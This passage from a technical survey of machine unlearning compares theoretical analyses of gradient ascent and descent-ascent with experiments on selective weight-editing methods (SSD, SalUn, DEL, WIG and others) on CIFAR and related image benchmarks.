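With 104 or more deleted examples, the descent-ascent equation has no finite solution, because the expression $we^w$ is never lower than $-1/e$ (about −0.368), its value at $w=-1$. With 110 deleted examples, the right-hand side of the equation is −1, so the objective has no stationary point and the weight diverges to minus infinity. If a tenth of all 10,000 examples had the feature, a random request for 1,000 deletions would include about 100 of them, give or take nine, so some random requests would have a finite solution and others would not.

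Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say in their main text that the descent-ascent solution is always the farthest from retraining. But their proof requires $f/r$ to be above a lower limit, and the table's first row falls below it. Their warning about early stopping is right in the second row, because even the first step goes in the wrong direction. In the fourth row a good stopping point exists but would be very hard to hit, because the weight needs to fall by only about 0.001 and descent-ascent is moving it toward a point 2.0 lower.

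Further training on the retain set does not always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show this with a two-weight network and 14 training points in four clusters, two positive and two negative. The best boundary misclassifies only one point, a negative one. The owner then deletes two of the four positive points in one cluster. Retraining leaves the boundary where it was, with 11 of the remaining 12 points correct. In descent-ascent, the loss terms for the two deleted points exactly cancel those for the two retained points at the same position, so the cluster drops out of the objective. The boundary moves to fit the lone negative point and misclassifies the two retained positives. Fine-tuning cannot undo the move because the new boundary is a local minimum of the retain loss, so any small change increases that loss. A different weighting of ascent and descent would fix this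 case, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that a similar counterexample exists for any weighting.

### The test on CIFAR-10

Experiments on real images prompted this theory. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran gradient ascent and descent-ascent on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images, three of them random and six made up of images that stood out in an analysis of how training images influence the network's predictions. For each forget set, they tried 35 combinations of step size and duration for ascent and 48 settings for descent-ascent. They ran every setting on 100 networks and used the 95th percentile of KLoM to compare the results with 100 retrained networks.

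Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. On the most influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On one random set, some ascent runs brought the deleted images closer to the retrained networks' predictions but did considerable damage elsewhere. A few runs seemed to work without breaking the network. Some were the ascent runs on ten random images that led to the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". Others were descent-ascent runs on 100 of the images that stood out in the influence analysis. These took about a quarter as much computation as retraining, which is a lot for deleting 0.2% of the data.

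The results are consistent with the logistic model, but an unbounded loss alone would also produce runs that do nothing at a small step size and collapse at a large one. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed to measure the dependence between the forget and retain sets and check whether damage increased with it. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues propose such a measure for future work, and they acknowledge that their theory does not rule out success with more complex models or methods.

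### Stability near the old minimum

The logistic model shows where descent-ascent would eventually settle. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* concerns an earlier stage, namely whether a network that starts near its old minimum ever leaves it. The analysis assumes that every training image has a zero gradient at the minimum. At a small displacement $w$ from there, the gradient for image $i$ is then $H_iw$, where the matrix $H_i$ describes how that image's loss curves in each direction. One step of descent-ascent multiplies the displacement by

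$$J_k=I-\frac{\eta(1-\alpha)}{B}\sum_{i\in R_k}H_i+\frac{\eta\alpha}{B}\sum_{i\in F_k}H_i$$

Here $R_k$ and $F_k$ are the retained and deleted images in the current batches, $B$ is the batch size and $\alpha$ is the weight on forgetting.

Along a single direction in weight space, let the loss have average curvature $h_R$ on the retained images and $h_F$ on the deleted ones. With step size $\eta$, the average step multiplies the displacement from the old minimum by $1-\eta\left[(1-\alpha)h_R-\alpha h_F\right]$. With $\alpha=0.3$ and equal curvatures, this factor is $1-0.4\eta h$, which is less than 1 for an ordinary step size, so the network drifts back to the old minimum and forgets nothing. At this $\alpha$, the average step leads away only if the deleted images curve the loss more than 2.3 times as strongly as the retained ones. Random batches can also move the network away, because some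 push it out and others pull it back. If these fluctuations are large enough, the average squared displacement grows even though the average step shrinks the displacement.

Whether that happens depends on coherence, the degree to which the loss curves in the same directions for different images. To define it, the paper forms a weighted average $M_{rf}$ of the two curvature matrices for every pair of a retained image $r$ and a deleted image $f$. It then builds a table $S$ that compares every pair with every other:

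$$S_{(r,f),(r',f')}=\left\|M_{rf}^{1/2}M_{r'f'}^{1/2}\right\|_F,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_{r,f}\lambda_{\max}(M_{rf})}$$

The bars with subscript $F$ denote the overall size of a matrix, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, which for a curvature matrix is the curvature in the steepest direction. More overlap between directions makes $\sigma$ larger. If $M$ is the average of all the $M_{rf}$, the network is certain to leave the old minimum when

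$$\lambda_{\max}(M)\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{n_r/B-1}+\alpha\,n_r\sqrt{n_f/B-1}\right)}$$

where $n_r$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of retained and deleted images. Higher coherence raises the threshold, and larger steps or smaller batches lower it. With 50 images in each set, batches of 10, $\alpha=0.1$, a step size of 0.5 and a maximum curvature of 2, the formula guarantees escape for any $\sigma$ up to about 71. If all 100 images curved the loss identically along one direction, $\sigma$ would be 2,500. The authors simulated systems of this size with made-up curvature matrices, and the observed boundary between staying and leaving followed the predicted one closely.

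The paper's weak point is that it counts any escape from the old minimum as successful unlearning, although a collapsed network has also escaped. Its test on real images does not separate the two. The test trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three levels of noise added to the images, on the theory that noisier images force more memorization and are easier to forget, and then ran descent-ascent on a tenth of the data. After 450 steps, the average forget loss was 2.5 at the lowest noise level and 5.6 at the highest, which fits the prediction, although the spread between runs was large. However, spreading the probability evenly over ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so all three groups of networks did worse than a blind guess on the deleted images. If the tenth was a random selection, that is severe over-forgetting. The results table includes no accuracy on retained or test images, so it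 does not show whether the networks still worked.

The same figures help explain why so many runs in the other CIFAR-10 experiment either barely changed the network or broke it. Repeated multiplication makes a displacement grow exponentially. At the lowest noise level, the forget loss rose from 0.07 to 2.5 between steps 200 and 450, roughly doubling every 50 steps. With such growth, a run looks inactive for a long time and then passes through the useful range quickly.

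The paper makes two statements about high coherence between the forget and retain sets that seem to conflict. According to the introduction, it causes forgetting steps to damage retained performance. According to a later passage, it causes ascent and descent to cancel, so that the network resists forgetting. The two describe the same situation at different settings. Near the minimum the losses are

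$$L_R=\tfrac12 w^{\top}H_Rw,\qquad L_F=\tfrac12 w^{\top}H_Fw$$

up to a constant, where $H_R$ and $H_F$ are the average curvature matrices of the two sets. If these are equal, the two losses match at every nearby point, just as they would if the forget and retain data were identical. No nearby network has then forgotten one set and kept the other, and the weighting decides only whether the network forgets nothing or damages both. High coherence between the sets comes close to this case. Low coherence between the sets leaves directions in which the forget loss rises steeply and the retain loss hardly changes.

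Because $\sigma$ is a single number, it cannot distinguish overlap between the two sets from overlap within one of them, and only overlap between them forces this choice. Computing $\sigma$ also requires a curvature matrix for every image, which the authors accept is impractical for large networks today.

*Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) applies a local analysis around the retrained network instead of the original one. It tested a two-layer network with 19,090 weights on handwritten digits. When the ascent term was weak, at a tenth of the theoretical stability limit for squared loss, descent-ascent had a balance point 0.0008 from the retrained weights for a random forget set and 0.0040 for a whole class. The original weights were 3.39 and 4.06 from the retrained weights, respectively. Descent-ascent can therefore have an almost perfect solution, but the experimenters found it by starting from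 the retrained network, which an owner does not have. The result does not show that a run from the original network would reach that solution.

### When one ascent step is enough

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single ascent step can succeed. They rely on a known property of two-class training with the logistic or exponential loss. If training continues for long enough, the weights of a linear classifier come to point in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, and in that direction they are a weighted sum of the training examples:

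$$w\approx\sum_i c_iy_ix_i$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label (1 or −1) and $c_i\ge 0$ measures how much the example matters to the boundary. An ascent step on example $l$ moves the weights along $-y_lx_l$, so a step of exactly the right length deletes that example's term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged.

The remaining sum is nearly what retraining would produce if the examples' vectors are almost perpendicular. Deleting the term changes the score of another example $x_t$ by $c_l$ times the inner product of $x_l$ and $x_t$, which is then close to zero. Melamed and colleagues extend the result to two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In these networks, a small change in the weights can switch some units on or off, so the proof constructs a slightly corrected network, very close to the unlearned one, in which every unit keeps its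 previous state on the retained examples. They also prove that the unlearning step preserves accuracy on new data when the data form two clusters in a very high-dimensional space.

The right step size differs for each example because the gradient of the exponential loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If an example's label times its score is 10, the gradient contains a factor of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, and the step size must be about $22{,}000\,c_l$ to compensate. In a test with ten points in 1,000 dimensions, Melamed and colleagues found that step sizes far from the prescribed value gave clearly worse results. For a set of deletions, the proof allows a separate coefficient for each example. The theorem does not cover ordinary gradient ascent, which uses one step size for the whole batch.

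The overlap condition also rules out CIFAR. For a two-layer network with $n$ hidden units and $m$ training examples of roughly unit length, the inner products between examples can be at most $0.01/(4mn)$, which is $5\times10^{-10}$ for 50,000 images and only 100 hidden units. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values. Even random unit vectors with that many entries typically have inner products of around 0.02, and photographs of the same kind of object overlap far more.

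### When the gradients vanish

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, reach an almost opposite conclusion about the information in the gradient. An overparameterized network has enough weights to fit all of its training data exactly, in many different ways. If the original model fits every example perfectly and the loss is then at its minimum, the gradient for every example is zero. An update that combines ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set and random noise then reduces to

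$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\text{noise}$$

No step size helps, because any multiple of a zero gradient is zero. The original model already has the lowest possible retain loss, so a low retain loss cannot define success. Block and colleagues define the correct result as the simplest model that fits the retain set, for example the one with the smallest weights.

This theorem is compatible with the one-step proof because it requires gradients of exactly zero, while the proof requires only very small ones. Cross-entropy and its two-class version, the logistic loss, never reach zero, so a tiny gradient remains and its direction still carries information about the example. The zero-gradient theorem also agrees with the stability analysis, which makes the same assumption. A network exactly at the old minimum would never move under the operator $J_k$, so that analysis starts from a small random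 displacement.

In practice, training stops before the fit is perfect, so some gradient remains, and repeated ascent steps can amplify it. Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve plus some false points at a constant height of 1.5, then tried to make it forget the false ones. Each figure below is the median, over 20 trials, of the largest distance between the network's output and the true curve.

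| Passes | Gradient ascent | Fine-tuning | Descent-ascent (NegGrad+) | Method of Block and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.70 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 27.7 | 1.85 | 1.81 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |

Gradient ascent kept pushing the output away from the false points without ever stopping. Descent-ascent was slightly better than fine-tuning after 100 passes but had become worse again by 1,000. Block and colleagues' own method alternates ordinary training on the retained examples with a search for smaller weights in directions that, to first order, leave the predictions on those examples unchanged. It needs no ascent, which suggests that the retained data and a preference for simple models can be enough to remove an error that the retained data contradict. Forgetting a correctly labelled photograph is a different problem, because nothing in the retained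 data contradicts it.

### Comparing the assumptions

The theorems reach different verdicts largely because they concern different data, different numbers of steps and different definitions of success.

| Analysis | Data or starting point | Steps | Success means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mavrothalassitis and colleagues | Deleted and retained examples share a feature | Until the weights settle | Ending nearer the retrained weights | Usually fails |
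| *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* | Small displacement from a perfect fit | Unlimited | Leaving the old minimum | Depends on coherence |
| Melamed and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular examples | One, of the right length | Nearly meeting the conditions for a widest-margin solution on the retain set | Succeeds |
| Block and colleagues | Exact fit with zero gradients | One update | The simplest model that fits the retain set | No effect apart from noise |

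The results in the first and third rows disagree most, and much of the disagreement comes from how much the examples overlap. If two examples are perpendicular, the dot product of their gradients in a linear model is zero, and forgetting one does not affect the other. If they share their only feature, the dot product is as large as it can be. CIFAR images lie between these extremes, so neither theorem predicts how unlearning will affect them.

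The definitions of success also differ in strictness. A network that collapses completely would satisfy the second row's definition. Melamed and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary for successful unlearning, but it isn't sufficient for two-layer networks. Many two-layer networks can meet the same conditions, so being close to one of them does not guarantee being close to the network that retraining would produce. For linear classifiers, the widest-margin solution is unique and the guarantee is much stronger.

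In experiments on real networks, gradients remained useful for unlearning even when the network fitted its data perfectly. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, made ResNet-18 networks of many widths forget 200 CIFAR-10 images. Networks wider than about a fifth of the standard width fitted the training data perfectly, and unlearning worked best on these, including with NegGrad, their name for a form of descent-ascent. They also compared each network's decisions before and after unlearning across 300 two-dimensional slices of the space of possible images. Wide networks could change their answers close to the deleted images and leave most others unchanged, while narrow networks were less able to make such local changes.

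Two features of the experiment help explain why its result differs from the theorem. The networks trained on cross-entropy, so their gradients were small but not zero. Alon and Dar also chose when to stop ascent, which has no stopping point of its own. After every pass, they scored the network on held-out images, and they kept the best pass from the best setting. For privacy requests, the score combined overall error with the gap between the error on deleted images and the error on held-out images of the same classes. An owner could do this without a retrained model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, by contrast, reported every setting they tried and used a stricter test. Alon and Dar measured privacy by an average error gap and a simple membership attack, neither of which would reveal whether the network had forgotten a minority of images too little or too much.

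## Tests of methods that edit selected weights

Gradient ascent and descent-ascent can change every weight in a network, including the many that retained images depend on. Selective methods first estimate which weights matter most for the forget set, then concentrate the changes on those. They differ in how they measure importance, how they change the chosen weights (adding noise, shrinking, resetting or training) and whether they then train on the retain set. Most of the evidence comes from papers that propose a method, and their authors also chose the methods to compare it with and the settings for all of them.

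### Calculating the retrained weights

Influence unlearning tries to calculate the retrained weights in one step from a quadratic approximation of the loss. Suppose the original weights $\theta^*$ are at a minimum of the total loss over all training images. Let $G_F$ be the sum of the deleted images' gradients at that point, and let $K_R$ be the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of the retained images' summed loss. At a minimum the gradients cancel, so those of the retained images sum to $-G_F$. If the weights move by $d$, the retained loss changes by about

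$$-G_F\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}K_R\,d$$

and this is lowest at

$$d=K_R^{-1}G_F$$

This is a Newton step on the retain loss. It is also an ascent step on the loss for the deleted images. The inverse curvature shortens this step in directions where the retain loss rises steeply and lengthens it where the retain loss is nearly flat.

The step is exact when the loss is quadratic. For example, a model might have a single parameter, $\theta$, and a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ for each of the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training sets $\theta$ to their mean, 4. To delete the 10, the method uses the gradient on that value, $G_F=4-10=-6$, and the curvature on the remaining values, $K_R=3$. The step is therefore −2, which moves $\theta$ to 2, the mean of the remaining values. Many implementations instead use the curvature of the whole training set, because they can compute it in advance. In this example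 that curvature is 4, so $\theta$ moves only to 2.5. The error is small when the deletion request covers a small part of the data.

Deep networks break most of these assumptions. With 11 million weights, $K_R$ has about $1.2\times10^{14}$ entries, so software can only approximate its inverse. A network with far more weights than it needs also has many directions with almost no curvature, where the formula divides by nearly zero. The usual fix is to add a constant $\delta$ to every curvature, but then $\delta$ largely determines how far the weights move. In a direction with a gradient of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.0001, the step is 10 without the fix, about 0.1 with $\delta=0.01$ and 0.001 with $\delta=1$. If the network fits the deleted images perfectly, $G_F=0$ and the weights don't move, which agrees with Block and colleagues' theorem. Finally, the quadratic describes the loss only near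 $\theta^*$, and a long step may leave that region.

Influence unlearning changed the network too little in one published test and too much in another. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used it to delete a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from ResNet-18. The network still labelled 100.0% of the deleted images correctly, against 94.6% for the retrained model, with no loss of test accuracy. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) tested the same kind of deletion request on the same architecture. Accuracy on the deleted images came within 2.2 points of the retrained model's, but test accuracy was 10.9 points lower than the retrained model's. Both papers included influence unlearning as a comparison for their own methods, so neither result shows the best it can do.

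### Noise in proportion to importance

Fisher forgetting, which Aditya Golatkar, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto introduced in 2020, uses diagonal Fisher information to decide how much random noise to add to each weight. This measure of a weight's importance is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight. Near a minimum of the loss it approximates the curvature, and it needs only first derivatives.

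A simplified derivation treats each weight separately. Let $h_j$ be the importance of weight $j$ to the retain set and $v_j$ the variance of the noise. The noise raises the retained loss by about $\tfrac12h_jv_j$ on average. Suppose that deleting the forget set would have moved the weight by about $s_j$. An observer who sees the noisy weight has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are $s_j$ apart, and the information available for this (the KL divergence between the curves) is $s_j^2/(2v_j)$. If $\mu$ sets how much forgetting counts, the best variance minimises

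$$\tfrac12h_jv_j+\mu\,\frac{s_j^2}{2v_j}\qquad\text{and is}\qquad v_j=s_j\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{h_j}}$$

The noise should therefore be strongest in weights that the forget set influenced a lot and that matter little for the retain set. If two weights have the same $s_j$ but one is 10,000 times less important to the retain set, that one gets 100 times the variance.

Weights with importance close to zero are the method's weak point. They get very large noise because the loss is flat at their current values, but it may not stay flat over the distance the noise moves them, and the method disturbs millions of weights at once. Foster and colleagues also recorded a collapse after a much smaller request than the rocket class. When they made ResNet-18 forget 100 random CIFAR-10 images, retained accuracy fell from 90.7% to 12.7%, close to the 10% of random guessing.

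*Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure. The researchers first removed 95% of a ResNet-18's weights, then used Fisher forgetting to delete the CIFAR-10 airplanes. The network still recognised 99.7% of the airplanes, and its test accuracy on the other classes was 94.4%, so the noise evidently had almost no effect. As with influence unlearning, one constant determines whether the method has no effect or ruins the network, and the quadratic approximation is a poor guide to choosing it.

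### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, leaves most weights alone and shrinks the others. Foster and colleagues begin with a cruder rule, which sets a weight to zero if it has any importance to the forget set. They reject it because that describes most weights in the network. The final algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the importance $I_{D,j}$ of every weight $j$ over the whole training set, once, and store it.
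2. Compute the importance $I_{F,j}$ of every weight over the forget set.
3. Select weight $j$ if $I_{F,j}>\alpha I_{D,j}$.
4. Multiply each selected weight by $\beta_j=\min\left(\lambda I_{D,j}/I_{F,j},\,1\right)$.

Suppose a weight has an importance of 0.05 on the forget set and 0.004 on the whole training set. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, the settings for ResNet-18 on CIFAR, the threshold is 0.04. The rule selects the weight and multiplies it by 0.004/0.05, leaving 8% of its value. With $\alpha=20$, the threshold is 0.08, so the weight does not change.

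The formula compares importance on the forget set with importance on the whole training set rather than the retain set. Foster and colleagues made this substitution to avoid recomputing importances for every request, and argue that the two are almost identical when the forget set is small. Suppose a weight's importance is 0.004 on the retain set and 0.05 on the forget set. If the request covers 1% of the data, the importance on the whole set is $0.99\times0.004+0.01\times0.05\approx0.0045$, and the rule still selects the weight and reduces it to 9% of its value. If the request covers 10%, the whole-set importance is 0.0086 and the threshold is 0.086, so the rule does not select the weight. If importances are averages over images, a weight's importance on a tenth of the data cannot be more than ten times its importance on all of it, so SSD with $\alpha=10$ selects nothing for a request of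 that size.

Random requests are also difficult for SSD because the original model trained on the deleted and retained images in the same way. Averages over 5,000 random images should therefore be close to averages over all 50,000, and most importance ratios should be near 1. SSD is much better suited to forgetting a distinctive class. It changed only 1.7% of the weights to forget the CIFAR-100 rockets. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and retained accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.5%, still above the retrained model's.

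SSD's results are fragile because a fixed selection threshold, $\alpha$, may not suit every class or network. When SSD removed the CIFAR-100 class "lamp" from ResNet-18, retained accuracy fell only from 76.39% to 76.08%. When it removed "baby", retained accuracy fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. Forget accuracy was zero both times. Foster and colleagues report in a note that raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 20 for "baby" gives a retained accuracy of 72.98%, with forget accuracy still at zero. The lower threshold had probably selected many weights that were important for other classes, perhaps because CIFAR-100 also contains boys, girls, men and women. They had searched for good settings on only two classes, rockets and a group of vehicles, then applied them to the rest. A fixed threshold can also select too few weights. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches,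 SSD left 36.9% accuracy on the deleted lamps, where retraining left none.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, replace the fixed threshold with one that depends on the size of the request. They fix $\lambda$ at 1 and place the threshold at the percentile

$$p=100-\log\left(1+100\,\frac{|F|}{|D|}\right)$$

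of the importance ratios. With natural logarithms, a request for 1% of the data selects the top 0.7% of weights, and a request for 10% selects the top 2.4%. (The printed formula takes the percentile of $I_D/I_F$, but the selection rule needs $I_F/I_D$.) The table gives retained accuracy followed by forget accuracy for ResNet-18. Neither paper reports a separate test accuracy for these requests.

| Request | Original | Retrained | SSD | Adaptive SSD |
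|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 class "baby" | 76.4 / 72.5 | 73.1 / 0 | 44.1 / 0 | 76.1 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 class "lamp" | 76.4 / 70.5 | 72.9 / 0 | 76.1 / 0 | 76.4 / 0 |
| "Baby" as a subclass | 82.5 / 87.0 | 81.5 / 80.0 | 79.3 / 8.9 | 78.8 / 0 |
| "Sea" as a subclass | 82.4 / 96.3 | 81.3 / 91.5 | 81.7 / 75.4 | 80.6 / 34.2 |
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | 90.7 / 95.3 | 91.5 / 94.1 | 88.7 / 93.6 | 90.7 / 95.3 |

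The adaptive threshold prevents the collapse on "baby", but it cannot be used to determine how much accuracy the model should keep on the forget set. Both versions over-forget the two subclasses, and the adaptive version does so more severely. On the 100 random images, the adaptive version's average accuracies are almost the same as the original model's.

Large requests remain risky because SSD has no training step to repair the damage it does. For the same reason, Foster and colleagues expect retained accuracy to decline eventually over repeated requests. In a separate test, Schoepf and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the delivery records in the training data, then made networks forget them. Adaptive SSD raised the largest network's test accuracy from 86.0% to 86.6% when 1% of the data was mislabelled, but lowered it from 86.6% to 82.5% when 10% was mislabelled.

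### Two later comparisons on one request

Most later methods follow the edit with training on the retain set, or combine the two. Bai et al. and Lee et al. both tested such methods by making a ResNet-18 forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, so their baselines can be compared. Bai et al. developed Spectral Saliency, and Lee et al. developed WIG.

| Paper | Network | Retained | Forget | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
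| Bai and colleagues | Retrained | 100.0 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| | SSD | 99.5 | 99.5 | 93.3 |
| | Sparsity penalty | 97.2 | 94.8 | 90.8 |
| | SalUn | 99.3 | 97.0 | 93.2 |
| | SalUn with Spectral Saliency | 99.4 | 97.1 | 93.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Retrained | 100.0 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| | SSD | 96.5 | 95.9 | 79.1 |
| | SalUn | 99.9 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| | WIG | 100.0 | 87.9 | 83.6 |

The two papers' retrained models differ by 12 points in forget accuracy, although the dataset, architecture and request are nominally the same. Lee and colleagues started from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes, and their networks generalise much less well than Bai and colleagues'. To match retraining, a method has to lower forget accuracy from about 100% by 18 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment but by only 5 in Bai and colleagues'. Raw scores from the two papers therefore should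 not be ranked together. SSD does poorly in both, as expected for a large random request. In principle, SSD is better suited to Lee and colleagues' request to delete all the CIFAR-10 dogs. It reduced forget accuracy to zero there, but test accuracy on the other classes was only 67.4%, compared with 84.9% after retraining.

### SalUn and random labels

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, came from Chongyu Fan and colleagues in 2023 and became a standard baseline. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set at the original weights and builds a mask $m$, with a 1 for each weight whose gradient is large and a 0 for every other weight. It then gives the deleted images random labels and trains on both sets, changing only the masked weights:

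$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,m\odot\nabla\left(L_{\text{random labels}}+L_R\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means weight-by-weight multiplication. Unlike gradient ascent, training on random labels limits the damage, because the loss on a random label has a minimum.

In both later comparisons, SalUn came much closer to retraining than SSD did, but it is less clear that SalUn's mask was the reason. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested random relabelling on all weights and with SalUn's mask, using ResNet-18 and a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Without the mask, forget accuracy was 1.7 points below the retrained model's and test accuracy was 4.9 points below. With the mask, which let training change 30% of the weights, forget accuracy was 3.8 points too high and test accuracy was 4.3 points too low. The mask therefore raised test accuracy by about half a point but moved forget accuracy further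 from the retrained model's.

Random labels also have an effect that accuracy does not measure. In the same experiment, a membership attack based on the network's confidence classed 24 percentage points more of the deleted images as unseen after SalUn than after retraining. SalUn had therefore over-forgotten these images as measured by confidence, even though it had under-forgotten them as measured by accuracy. A plausible reason is that training on contradictory labels lowers the probability of the right answer on particular images but still leaves it the most probable answer. Without the mask, the difference was 32 points, which suggests that the labels cause most of it.

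Lee and colleagues found a more serious weakness by using U-LiRA, which identified forgotten images with 81.6% accuracy after SalUn and 75.5% after plain fine-tuning. Close agreement on the three accuracies is therefore weak evidence that SalUn has removed an image's influence.

### Removing weights before or during unlearning

Jinghan Jia, Jiancheng Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that unlearning is easier in a sparse network, one in which most weights are zero. One version adds a penalty to fine-tuning, so that training minimises

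$$L_R(\theta)+\gamma\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

The penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same rate. The retain loss counteracts this pull for weights that help lower it, but not for weights that were useful only for the deleted images. The method therefore selects weights without using the forget set, but the penalty also shrinks useful weights.

In Bai and colleagues' experiment, this gave a forget accuracy of 94.8%, close to the retrained model's 94.6%, but test accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with retraining. The same method failed on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, probably because the penalty was too weak. After a request to delete a random tenth of the data, forget accuracy was 99.96%, against 59.4% for the retrained model, and test accuracy was 60.4%. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' tuned version did better on a random tenth of CIFAR-10, with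 forget accuracy 1.8 points below the retrained model's and test accuracy 0.6 points below.

The other version prunes first and unlearns afterwards. Lee and colleagues removed the smallest 95% of ResNet-18's weights, then trained the rest again from their values early in training. The owner would have to do this before any request arrives, because it takes most of another training run. When the request was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the pruned network gave 93.4% retained, 90.4% forget and 88.3% test accuracy. Retraining the pruned network gave 100.0%, 93.8% and 93.4%. Influence unlearning did better here on a whole class than it had on random images. It reduced accuracy on airplanes to 10.6%, with 97.5% retained and 91.6% test accuracy, while retraining gave 93.8% test accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained their unpruned networks with a different recipe, so these figures do not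 isolate the benefit of pruning.

### Resetting weights and training them again

Deletion by Example Localization, or DEL, replaces the chosen weights with fresh random values and trains them on the retain set. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues took the idea from research on where networks memorise individual images. They score each weight by

$$s_j=|\theta_j\,g_j|$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the forget loss. To first order, this is how much the forget loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight with a large gradient but a tiny value gets a low score, whereas SalUn would select it. DEL then averages the highest scores within each channel, a group of weights that together produce one feature map, and resets whole channels until it has used a set budget, usually 30% of all weights. The final step trains those weights and the output layer on the retain set, with everything else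 fixed.

The main test used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and two requests to forget about 5,000 images each. One request covered a random tenth of the data, and the other covered half of the birds and half of the dogs. The table gives differences from the retrained model in percentage points, so a positive forget figure means under-forgetting.

| Method | Random: forget | Random: test | Birds and dogs: forget | Birds and dogs: test |
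|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +2.0 | +2.0 | +5.6 | +1.6 |
| SSD | −1.6 | −11.6 | +11.2 | −2.7 |
| SalUn | +3.8 | −4.3 | +2.8 | −4.6 |
| DEL | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 | −2.2 |

Retained accuracy after DEL was 100.0% on the request for birds and dogs. DEL came closest to the retrained model's forget accuracy on both requests, and its confidence-based membership score was within a point of the retrained model's. The retrained models are a questionable reference because they trained for only 20 passes at half the learning rate, while the original models trained for 50. This may be why fine-tuning scored higher on the test set than retraining. On a larger problem, a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet classes, DEL's forget accuracy was also within a point of the retrained model's, but its test accuracy fell by 5.2 points, compared with 0.5 for fine-tuning.

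Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also tested whether it matters which weights are edited, or only how many. They built random masks with the same number of channels in each layer, covering 16% of the weights, then reset and trained the weights in those masks. Forget accuracy ended 8.6 points above the retrained model's, compared with 2.9 points for DEL's choice, so the choice of weights matters for forgetting at this budget. DEL's choice lost slightly more test accuracy (2.6 points against 1.9).

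A further experiment tested whether choosing channels requires information about the forget set, by selecting them either by the size of their weights alone or by gradients over the whole training set. On the birds and dogs, selecting by weight size missed the forget target by 6.0 points and selecting by whole-set gradients missed it by 2.5, compared with 1.6 for the rule that used the forget set. On the random request, the errors were 1.3, 1.7 and 0.7 points in the same order, with margins of error of 0.4 to 0.7. A random request draws deleted and retained images from the same pool, so few weights may matter especially to the forget set. Resetting generally important weights would then work about as well.

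WIG, for "weight initialization based on gradient similarity", selects nearly the opposite weights from SSD. To stop later fine-tuning from reinforcing features that both sets share, it resets the weights whose gradients look most alike on the two sets:

1. For each weight, collect its gradients on the forget set and on the whole training set, and fit a bell curve to each collection.
2. Measure the area that lies under both curves. It is 1 if they coincide, and about 0.62 if they have the same width and their centres are one standard deviation apart.
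3. In each layer, give the weights with the largest overlap fresh random values.
4. Train the whole network on the retain set.

WIG never trains on the forget set, so it does not push the loss or confidence on the deleted images towards an artificial value. This probably explains its best result, a U-LiRA accuracy of 59.6%, which is much closer to guessing than the accuracy after SalUn or fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues also swapped labels between some airplanes and automobiles before training, then asked each method to forget the mislabelled images. On the test set, the retrained network confused the two classes 31 times, compared with 28 times after WIG, 46 after SalUn, 297 after fine-tuning and 486 after SSD.

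WIG does less well on the ordinary accuracies. When the request was to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, WIG's forget accuracy was 5.5 points above the retrained model's, while SalUn's was 0.9 points above. When the request was to delete all the dogs, WIG reached 100.0% retained accuracy, zero forget accuracy and 80.8% test accuracy, compared with test accuracies of 84.9% for the retrained model and 86.2% for SalUn. WIG still has the best average gap on both requests because Lee and colleagues average three membership scores and forget accuracy but leave out test accuracy. They chose every method's settings to minimise this average, while keeping accuracy above 90% of the retrained model's where possible.

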